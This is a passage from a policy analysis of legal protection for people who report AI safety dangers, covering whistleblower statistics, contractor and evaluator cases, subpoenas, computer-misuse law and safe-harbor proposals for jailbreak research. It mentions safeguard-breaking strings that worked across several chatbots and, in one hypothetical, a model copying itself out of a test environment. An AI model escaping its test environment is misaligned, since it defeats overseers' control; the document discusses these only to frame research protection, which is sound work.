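Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and searched news archives to find who first exposed each fraud.

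The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees revealed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes policing such fraud, revealed 7%.

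Access to inside information is part of the explanation. People who had it were 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud than people who didn't, though this effect disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger penalties. They also warn that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others credited with revealing frauds, so 17% may understate employees' share.

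The newest large fraud survey, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases that members of this association of fraud examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audits, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Multiplying these figures suggests that employee tips exposed about 24% of all the frauds, and tips from customers and vendors about 14%. A reporting system that accepted tips only from employees would have missed many of the frauds in that second group.

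*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, working from interviews, press reports and academic sources.

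At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were employees of the organisation that did wrong. The two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility. Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers (the range reflects cases where the sources were unclear). Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

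Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small, that nearly three quarters of the cases are American, and that it includes only people whose warnings eventually succeeded and became famous. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but people who stay anonymous seldom appear on such lists. The retaliation figures are also hard to generalise, since a dramatic punishment can make a case famous, while a contractor who quietly stops getting work may never make the news.

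Dyck and colleagues found even more retaliation, though on weaker evidence. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure excludes the 45% of employee-revealed cases in which nobody was named.

The share of employees ranges from 17% to over 90% largely because the studies counted different things. Lists of notable whistleblowers mostly include people who betrayed an employer's confidence, so they leave out most customers who complained and journalists who investigated. ACFE's survey counts anyone who sent a tip. Dyck and colleagues counted whoever first exposed a fraud, by whatever means. Their method comes closest to measuring what an AI regulator would want to know, and it gives employees the smallest share, 17%.

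None of these figures applies directly to AI. In ACFE's cases, staff were defrauding their employer, so the employer usually had good reason to welcome a tip, which a developer that has understated a test result does not. The corporate frauds are a closer match because management was often responsible, but the evidence was in company accounts that outsiders could not see.

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, so academics and ordinary users may find a larger share of dangerous behavior than customers find of fraud. They are much less likely to discover that a company hid what it knew, or to find a danger before release. The useful witnesses in those cases are the people who saw the tests, and four of them in the example (the red-teamer, the data worker, the evaluator and the former employee) are not on the developer's payroll. The fraud studies give a good reason to protect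 such people but no way to estimate how many warnings a narrow law would lose.

### Contractors and vendor workers who complained

Few public cases involve AI contractors who suffered after raising a safety concern. Most of the known disputes are about pay and working conditions.

The clearest case involving AI safety is that of Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, months before its release. In an account published in November 2023, he said he had thought the company's safety measures were too weak for such a capable model, talked it over with people outside the company and taken his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme. He understood that the company objected to his discussing the model with outsiders.

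That explanation would matter in court, because a developer may legitimately remove a tester who breaks a confidentiality agreement, and none of the American laws in the table would have protected Labenz's conversations with outsiders. A whistleblower law ought to protect internal reports like his approach to the board. S. 1792 would cover it if OpenAI had paid him for the work, since he could reasonably have believed that a board member had the authority to act. SB 53 would cover it only if a court treated him as an employee.

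In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, for the contractor Appen, raised a concern about both safety and working conditions. He wrote to Congress that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard a dangerous product. Appen dismissed him and several colleagues within weeks. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who organise, alleging retaliation for speaking out about their conditions.

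A worker in Stackhouse's position needs a law that covers mixed complaints. Someone who says raters have 3 minutes to check a medical answer is complaining about her workload and also describing how a dangerous answer gets through. Under the "contributing factor" rule in S. 1792, she would not have to show that the safety part of her letter was the main reason for her dismissal. She would still need a reasonable belief that the company was failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and a general worry about haste might not qualify.

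Other cases are labour disputes. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, another contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products. Some of the workers said the company was punishing them for protesting about pay and job insecurity. Google answered that they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions. An AI safety law should not cover complaints only about wages, which labour law already covers. But a developer could give Google's answer to a vendor's worker who had reported a dangerous model.

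Kenyan courts have let a subcontractor's former worker pursue a case against the company that used the subcontractor. Sama, which later supplied annotators for ChatGPT, dismissed Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he led a campaign for better pay and conditions among Facebook content moderators. According to TIME, Sama told him that he had put its relationship with Facebook at risk. He sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, which argued that it had never employed him. A Kenyan labour court ruled in 2023 that the case against Meta could go ahead, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The dispute was about content moderation and working conditions, not AI safety, and the rulings did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

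There are too few known safety cases to tell how often developers punish contractors for warnings. It may rarely happen, or contractors who see a danger may keep quiet or lose work without learning why. Labenz could describe what happened to him partly because he had another career.

### The growing role of outside evaluators

The importance of outside evaluators is growing faster than their legal protection. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, received access to internal Anthropic data in 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

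METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. This resembles the example in the table, though the report concerned the pace of progress and METR could publish its criticism. If a developer responded to such a review by withdrawing access, the evaluator's staff would have no clear claim against it under SB 53 or S. 1792 as introduced. An evaluator that has seen the redacted evidence may also be the only outsider who can tell whether a company's public account is fair, but its agreement with the company may forbid it to explain why.

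The number of people in this position is about to rise, because the White House's deadline for hiring outside auditors falls at the end of December. According to Reuters, six companies have agreed to meet it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies will choose and pay these auditors themselves.

Financial auditors have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client in the year of the revelation or shortly afterwards. When someone else exposed the fraud, 14–15% of auditors lost the client, compared with about 5% of auditors of large companies in general. The company initiated 91% of the whistleblowing auditors' departures. The researchers found no significant evidence that these auditors won enough new clients to make up for those they lost.

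The comparison includes only about 16 auditors who blew the whistle, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. Still, the gap is wide, and an AI evaluator may be more vulnerable than an auditor, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while a large accounting firm that loses one client has hundreds of others.

The same study also suggests that outsiders find more fraud when they have a clear duty to look for it. Auditors revealed 6% of the frauds before a stricter auditing standard took effect in late 2002, and 24% afterwards. The standard may not explain the whole increase, because the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose accounts concealed huge debts, had just made auditors more careful. If mandatory AI audits had a similar effect, auditors would uncover more misleading safety reports and would more often risk angering the companies that pay them.

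### What narrow wording cost under Sarbanes-Oxley

An ambiguous definition can leave people unprotected even when legislators meant to cover them. A well-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower section didn't say clearly whether it covered people who worked for public companies' private subsidiaries.

Employees lost almost every case that the Labor Department decided. In a letter from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2008), Senators Leahy and Grassley cited press figures that employees had won 17 of 1,273 complaints and that the department had dismissed 841. By the end of June 2010, the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). In October 2010, the senators wrote again that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of about 1,600 cases.

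The October letter says that "many" of the cases behind the last figure failed because of the subsidiary problem, but gives no number. The press release that River Cities' Reader (2010) printed with the letter gives the impression that this problem explained the whole figure, and people often cite it that way. Lawyers who defended companies said the cases failed because the complaints were weak.

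The employer's status was an important reason employees lost early cases, but not the main one. The department's investigators had ruled against employees in 348 of the cases filed by mid-July 2005, and gave an identifiable reason in 324. In 50 of those 324 (15%), one reason was that the law did not cover the employer. Administrative judges, who heard appeals, gave that reason in 24 of the 83 cases (29%) that employees lost up to June 2006.

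Most of those employers were private companies, which Congress had not tried to cover. About 10% of the investigators' 50 cases and 42% of the judges' 24 involved subsidiaries. The disputed reading therefore contributed to between 1% and 2% of employees' losses before investigators and about 12% of those before judges. More often, investigators found that the report had not contributed to the punishment (35% of losing cases), and judges found that the employee had missed the deadline, which was then only 90 days (34%).

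If the same proportions held for 1,000 dismissals, the subsidiary problem would have contributed to between 15 and 120 of them. The true number could be higher because judges began to read the law more strictly in late 2004, investigators seem to have done the same, and most of the 1,000 dismissals came later. Many people with good claims may also have read the early decisions and never filed.

The history doesn't show that a wider definition would have protected a thousand whistleblowers, because most would still have had to prove that the company punished them for the report, and to file in time. S. 1792 gives people longer to sue, up to six years after the retaliation or three years after discovering the relevant facts. But Congress took eight years to add subsidiaries to Sarbanes-Oxley, and a data worker who lost her job in the first year of S. 1792 might wait as long to learn whether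 the developer counted as her employer.

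## What protection can do for a researcher with no employer

An open definition would cover the academic who got the pathogen answers out of the released product, but reinstatement and back pay would not help her. If the developer closed her account and threatened to sue, she would want the account restored, the threat withdrawn and her legal fees paid. An open definition would therefore need new remedies, like the direct court action AIWI and CARMA propose for evaluators.

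### What a developer can do to an outsider

A developer has several ways to punish a researcher it doesn't employ, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What the developer does | What US law offers now | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Closes her account | Very little, since the terms of use usually allow it | An independent appeal, a refund and a court order to reopen the account |
| Ends early access, free credits or a grant | Only what a contract promises | Restored access, or access and money from an independent body |
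| Threatens a suit under computer-misuse or copyright law | Defences that she can usually raise only after the company sues | A statutory defence for good-faith research, with legal fees if she wins |
| Sues for breach of contract or defamation | In most states, a quick way to end weak claims aimed at speech | The same in every court, and a rule making bans on safety research unenforceable |
| Serves a subpoena for her records | A judge can narrow or cancel it | Early review, payment of her costs and secrecy for her sources |

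These remedies serve three different rights, which an open definition can fail to distinguish. A right to report protects a person for telling a regulator, or perhaps the public, what she knows. Immunity for research methods protects how she found it out, such as by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A right of access requires the developer to let her examine the system. The academic could have the right to send her findings to the attorney general and still lose a lawsuit over how she obtained them.

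Account suspension is the best-documented punishment. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but they describe one artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" and whose account the company repeatedly suspended without warning or explanation. Repeated suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

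Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do safety research. As they acknowledge, it leaves out anyone who had avoided such research because of the terms of use, so it cannot show how much research the threat prevents.

A university post gives a researcher little protection against retaliation by a company. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Public examples of a company withdrawing a grant over a safety finding are harder to find, perhaps because a funder can decline to renew instead. A ban on retaliation would be difficult to enforce in such cases, and funding from a source the developer doesn't control would protect researchers more reliably.

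### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The most widely reported dispute between a frontier developer and outside critics is about subpoenas, legal demands for evidence that a party to a lawsuit can serve even on people who have no part in the case. In 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, was suing OpenAI to stop its conversion to a for-profit company. That summer and autumn, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticised the same plan. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported at least seven recipients by mid-October.

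One was Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and had three full-time employees. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, the demand covered all documents and communications about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI".

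The Midas Project is a watchdog that had one employee and an income of less than $75,000 the year before. It had to disclose who funded it, when and how much they gave, and hand over everything it had on OpenAI's governance. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

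Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether the groups were working with a competitor. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in litigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also said OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments for "harmonization with other standards". Encode and the Midas Project both deny that Musk funds them.

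Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about Musk's money. It is weaker for the request about SB 53, because Encode's messages to legislators would reveal its lobbying strategy no matter who paid for the lobbying. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how even the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. The court also had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's demands. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported at the end of August that a magistrate judge had blocked further inquiry into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

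Answering or fighting a subpoena costs money. Encode told OpenAI it would not hand over any documents, and by October it had heard nothing more. Free legal representation saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. A jury later threw out Musk's suit, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

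The subpoenas also put insiders at risk. The Midas Project had co-published a report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and complying fully would have revealed their identities to the company. A law that protects former employees is less useful to them if their old employer can get their names from an outsider they confided in.

An open definition might not have helped these groups. Most of them were criticising a corporate restructuring rather than reporting a dangerous model. They would also have had to prove that the company meant to retaliate, when it had a real lawsuit to defend and courts are reluctant to punish a party for seeking evidence. A rule about subpoenas would help more. Federal procedure already requires whoever serves a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden, and lets a judge make them pay the recipient's legal fees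 if they don't. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay those fees. Congress could require a developer to pay them when it subpoenas an outsider who has raised a safety concern, and could let the recipient hide sources' names until a judge has ruled.

### Laws against silencing lawsuits

A critic may already have strong protection if a developer sues her. Most American states have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which are suits meant to silence people who speak on public matters. Under section 425.16 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, the defendant can ask the court to strike the claim early. She has to show that it arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, and the company must then show that the claim has at least minimal merit. Neither step depends on her job or qualifications. The court normally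 halts evidence-gathering in the meantime. If the court strikes the claim, the company pays her legal fees.

The law has already helped people who study technology companies from outside. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. X accused the group of breaking the site's terms of service and sought millions of dollars for lost advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California struck the state-law claims and dismissed the rest, writing that the case was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech".

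An AI researcher couldn't count on the same result. The federal appeals court that covers California doesn't apply the state's law to claims under federal statutes, so the judge had to consider X's computer-misuse claim separately. He dismissed it because X had not properly alleged the kind of loss the statute requires. A developer that could show such a loss might avoid dismissal. The California law also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, which it can do without going to court, or from subpoenaing a researcher, because a subpoena is not a claim against the person who receives it.

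The EU adopted a directive on the same subject in 2024 and gave member states until 7 May 2026 to implement it. It protects anyone who takes part in public debate, but only in civil cases with a cross-border element. Courts can dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and make claimants pay costs and penalties for abusive suits. A researcher who lives in Berlin and faces an abusive suit in San Francisco can also ask a German court for compensation. The United States has no equivalent protection against federal claims brought in federal court.

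### The legal risks of testing a model

Speech laws offer less help if the complaint is about how a researcher obtained her findings. The main American statute on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It is unclear how this applies to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. That should help the academic, who logged in to her own account and asked questions that the terms prohibited. It would help less if she had tricked the model into revealing other customers' files.

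Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act adds a second risk because it forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers have an exemption. Supporters of AI research asked for one too, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office thought companies' terms of use and account bans were the main obstacles to the research, and an exemption would not have changed either.

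Companies have used both statutes against security researchers, but lawsuits by AI developers against safety researchers are much harder to find. OpenAI came close in 2024, when it answered a copyright suit from the New York Times partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But OpenAI was defending itself, and its opponent was a large company with lawyers.

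Criminal prosecution is less likely. In 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its definition covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Researchers don't need an employer or formal qualifications to meet this definition, so a careful amateur can qualify.

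The policy has large gaps for AI. It binds prosecutors but not companies, which can still bring civil claims, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). The Department can also change it without asking Congress. The policy is also about security. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asks, no break-in has occurred, and the fault may not count as a "security flaw". HackerOne, which runs programmes through which companies invite outsiders to find flaws, asked the Department in its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) to protect research into the trustworthiness of AI systems as well. Two years later its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, still said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

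### The safe-harbor proposals

Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to fix the problem themselves by making two voluntary promises. One, the legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue. Under their model wording, the company treats good-faith research as authorised under the computer-misuse act, gives up claims under section 1201 and waives any terms of use that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that she acted in good faith.

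The technical safe harbor covers researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, would not restrict work because it might hurt the company's interests, and would reinstate, after a transparent appeal, anyone it had suspended by mistake. Longpre and colleagues treat this as a separate promise because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a research project by closing the researcher's account.

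In return, a researcher would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid damaging systems or invading anyone's privacy. If she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

The paper takes a principle from earlier work on social media research, that a safe harbor should set conditions of access rather than decide who gets access. A researcher claims the protection by showing afterwards that she followed the rules. This comes close to an open definition of who is protected. It also partly addresses the worry that criminals would use the safe harbor, since someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and uses them has broken the conditions, whatever motives they claim.

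The protection then depends on who judges whether the researcher acted in good faith. A company is poorly placed to judge this when the researcher has written an embarrassing report about its model. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" on the question in their existing policies, and they called changing this the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

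A voluntary promise also can't protect anyone from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them, so Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments issue guidance and, where necessary, legislate. That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They argued that companies implicitly threaten to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws, and that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

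*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper by Longpre, Klyman and others, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. It also proposed that developers accept reports on a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for the people who send them, and that shared arrangements be set up to pass each report to every company it affects. In 2023, for example, researchers found strings of text that broke the safeguards of several openly available models, and the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Someone who makes a discovery like that has to deal with several developers, and a promise of protection from one doesn't stop the others from suing or banning her.

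### What companies have promised

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. The word "academic" may imply that a credential is required, and someone who tests models on weekends could reasonably wonder whether it includes her.

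Other arrangements protect people the company has picked. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers, whom it selects by application and can call on for as little as five to ten hours a year. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its safeguards on biology questions. Participants had permission to attack the model, but they had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings, so they were not free to publish what they found.

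Anthropic's disclosure policy covers researchers the company hasn't selected, but it restricts whom they may tell. According to CyberScoop, they must avoid disclosing a vulnerability "to a third party or to the public" without notice from the company. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Read literally, though, "a third party" could include the attorney general of California. A company may have good reasons to delay publication while it fixes a flaw, but those reasons don't apply to a confidential report to a regulator. A statutory right to report should override such a restriction.

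In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties sue over authorised work. It goes further than the Justice Department's policy because it extends to AI safety and other unexpected behavior. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance on the older version for security research, excludes extortion and refers disputes about good faith to common best practice. That standard is vague, but it does not leave the decision to the company alone.

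The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a hospital builds a chatbot on another company's model, it can authorise tests of the chatbot, but the model's developer could still object to attacks on the model. HackerOne lists Anthropic among the organisations that trust its services, but when it announced the framework, it named no company that had adopted it.

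The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a firmer commitment. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to take legal action over the testing or publication as long as the evaluators follow rules on privacy, public safety and disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies make this promise to evaluators who have applied and met their criteria, so it does less for an outsider who just opens an account.

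### Europe's vetted researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, gives some researchers a legal right to see data that a company would rather keep private. Under Article 40, a "vetted researcher" can obtain internal data from designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or to children's health. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025.

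Unlike the rights in the UN Declaration, this one is open only to researchers who meet set conditions. An applicant must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. She must also show that she can keep the data secure and confidential and that the project needs the data she asks for, and she must promise to publish the results free of charge. A national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European headquarters, decides whether she qualifies.

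These conditions exclude freelance investigators, journalists not affiliated with a research institution, consultants who work for companies, and even capable hobbyists. The preamble allows some civil society groups to count as research organisations if they do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, so an established digital rights group may qualify.

The drafters were strict because internal data can reveal what individual users read and whom they write to, and can contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Anyone who loses control of the data harms people who never agreed to take part in the research. A university has ethics committees and security staff, and a regulator can find the university again if something goes wrong.

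Affiliation is still a rough test of whether a researcher can be trusted with data. Aleksandr Kogan worked at the University of Cambridge, and his app collected the data on up to 87 million Facebook users that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Act's conditions on commercial independence and data security address the risk of such a transfer more directly than its requirement that researchers hold an institutional post.

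The Act drops the institutional requirement for data that anyone can already see, such as public posts. Researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and handle the data safely. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. The fine did not compensate researchers, but it put more pressure on X than a lawsuit over one closed account would have.

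The Act wasn't written for frontier models, and it covers a developer's internal safety tests only if they concern a service that the Commission has designated. It is most useful as a precedent for who should decide which researchers get access. X could not avoid the duty by preferring friendly researchers, whereas developers that run access programmes for AI research choose the participants themselves. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped, and some applicants never heard back.

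### Which rights need a credential

A right to report needn't depend on credentials, and American law already gives everyone a narrow version of it. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has made it a federal crime to retaliate against "any person" for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Retaliation includes interfering with the person's livelihood, and the maximum sentence is ten years. But the provision doesn't let the victim sue and doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so it would seldom help someone who reports an AI model. A civil version that covered AI dangers would fit well with the public reporting channel in the FRONTIER Act.

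Federal law also protects some of what ordinary customers publish. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or "performance assessments" of a product. Terms of use for an AI model are a standard-form contract, and a safety test resembles a performance assessment, so a researcher could argue that the act voids a term forbidding her to publish her results. The act would not clearly protect any jailbreak she used to get them, and it would not oblige the company to keep her as a customer.

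Immunity for research methods generally doesn't need to depend on credentials either, because a court can examine whether the researcher did only what was needed to prove the flaw, kept dangerous details private, and reported them promptly. The same test can apply to a retired chemist or a professor, and the Justice Department's definition is already based on conduct.

The case for prior approval is stronger when the test itself is dangerous or criminal. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorised testers check whether AI models can generate images of child sexual abuse, tests that would otherwise expose them to prosecution. Few people would want that exemption to cover anyone who later claimed to have been doing research.

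Protecting a researcher's account is harder than protecting her from a lawsuit. A court has months to decide whether she acted in good faith, but a developer that sees an account asking for help with a pathogen has to act at once, and it can't tell a careful academic from a terrorist by reading the prompts. A law that forbade it to suspend her would be reckless. She, like any other user, could instead have the right to a quick appeal to someone independent of the company. For a project likely to trigger the safeguards every day, prior approval would suit both sides better. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers and take responsibility for misuse of the accounts they issue. They acknowledge that a developer might accept only a few partners and leave out its critics.

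A right of access to unreleased models or internal records needs vetting, because researchers could leak a model's weights or other customers' data. But the vetting can cover the project and its security without requiring the applicant to hold an academic post. A regulator could ask applicants what they want to examine, who is paying them and where they will keep the data, and could let them work on a secure system that a university or public laboratory runs. The retired chemist might pass that test, whereas under the Digital Services Act she would first have to persuade a research organisation to take her on.

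## Where a broad definition invites abuse, and which limits answer it

Few people would object to protecting the retired chemist. Opponents of an open definition worry about others who might use it: someone who invents a danger, a poor performer who reports a danger to keep her job, a spy, a person who posts weapon instructions to prove a flaw, or someone who sends a regulator large numbers of pointless complaints.

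A legislature can respond to the risk of abuse by limiting who qualifies, as California did, or by limiting what people may do without losing protection. The EU Whistleblower Directive combines a broad work-based definition with detailed conduct rules, so it shows how far such rules can go.

### False and reckless reports

A false report can do damage before anyone disproves it. Investigators ask for documents, managers spend days answering questions, and the developer may postpone a release. The minimum standards in the UN's Fact Sheet 29 would not help, because they contain no rule against lying.

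Deliberate lies seem to be a small minority of reports, but the evidence is poor. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for companies, finds that its typical client confirms a little under half of the reports it investigates. An unconfirmed report isn't necessarily false, since the proof may have gone missing or the conduct may have been real but permitted. In 2019 a Swiss university surveyed roughly 1,400 companies in four European countries and put abusive reports at less than a tenth of the total, but the companies themselves decided which reports to call abusive. A manager has a motive to call an accusation against him malicious, and companies may have recorded skilful lies as true reports. Neither source is about AI safety, where honest experts can disagree about whether a test result shows a danger.

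The Directive treats careless people and liars differently. It protects people only if they had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that their information was true. Someone who carelessly passes on a wild story loses that protection but faces no penalty under the Directive. Article 23 requires member states to punish people who knowingly report or publish false information, and to provide compensation for anyone harmed. Similarly, in the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to a federal official can face five years in prison.

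The reporter's motives don't matter under the Directive. Ganz and Koch want American statutes to include the same rule, because employers often point to a reporter's mixed motives to attack otherwise valid claims.

Requiring reasonable grounds will exclude some people who turn out to be right. The Directive's preamble supports protecting people who raise reasonable suspicions without firm evidence, but not people who pass on unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay. Suppose a receptionist overhears two engineers say that a model copied itself out of a test environment. She has only hearsay and cannot get better evidence, but a regulator would want to know. The regulator could still accept her tip, but she might have no claim if her employer fired her for sending it.

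Penalties for lying can also frighten honest people, especially in AI, where the developer often owns the records that would support a report. A company could warn an evaluator that it will accuse her of making a false claim and ask prosecutors to investigate. A statute can reduce that risk by requiring proof that she knew the claim was false.

### Reports made to save a job

An employee who expects her manager to fire her for poor work could send a safety report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. She might not even have to lie, because most developers probably have some weakness that an employee could reasonably describe as a danger. Under a rule that motives don't matter, the company couldn't defeat her claim by showing that she only wanted to keep her salary. Gandhi's warning that people might take unfair advantage of SB 53 fits this case.

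AIWI and CARMA want S. 1792 to include a 90-day presumption of retaliation, an idea Ganz and Koch take from a California law, SB 497. The presumption would give employees more reason to file reports just to protect their jobs. An employee could file a report the day after a bad review, and the company would then have to justify any dismissal over the next 90 days.

Nobody has good figures on how often people abuse whistleblower protections, because the record shows a report followed by a dismissal whether the employee was honest or opportunistic. In the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases, investigators often found that the report had played no part in the punishment, but that finding doesn't show why the employee made the report.

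The best available limit is the employer's defence that it would have taken the same action without the report. If a manager recorded an employee's poor work in March and the employee reported a danger in April, the March record will usually be good evidence. The defence works less well for a young company that keeps few personnel records. It can also protect an unscrupulous manager who starts a file on anyone likely to complain.

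Financial penalties are less useful. The aviation safety statute that supplies S. 1792's burden of proof lets the Labor Department award an employer up to $1,000 in legal fees if a complaint is frivolous or made in bad faith. That amount would hardly deter a well-paid AI engineer, and one large enough to do so would also deter honest employees.

Protecting outsiders adds little to the usual form of this problem, because they have no job at the developer to save, but they may have accounts they want to keep. A user who expects a developer to ban him for running scams could file a safety report and then claim that the ban was retaliation. A popular AI product has many millions of users, so even a tiny share of them could bring a lot of claims. A statute could require a banned user to show that whoever closed the account, or set the rule that closed it, knew about the report. That would defeat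 most claims about automated bans, but also the claims of some honest researchers who can't find out how the developer made its decision.

### *Lawson v. FMR*

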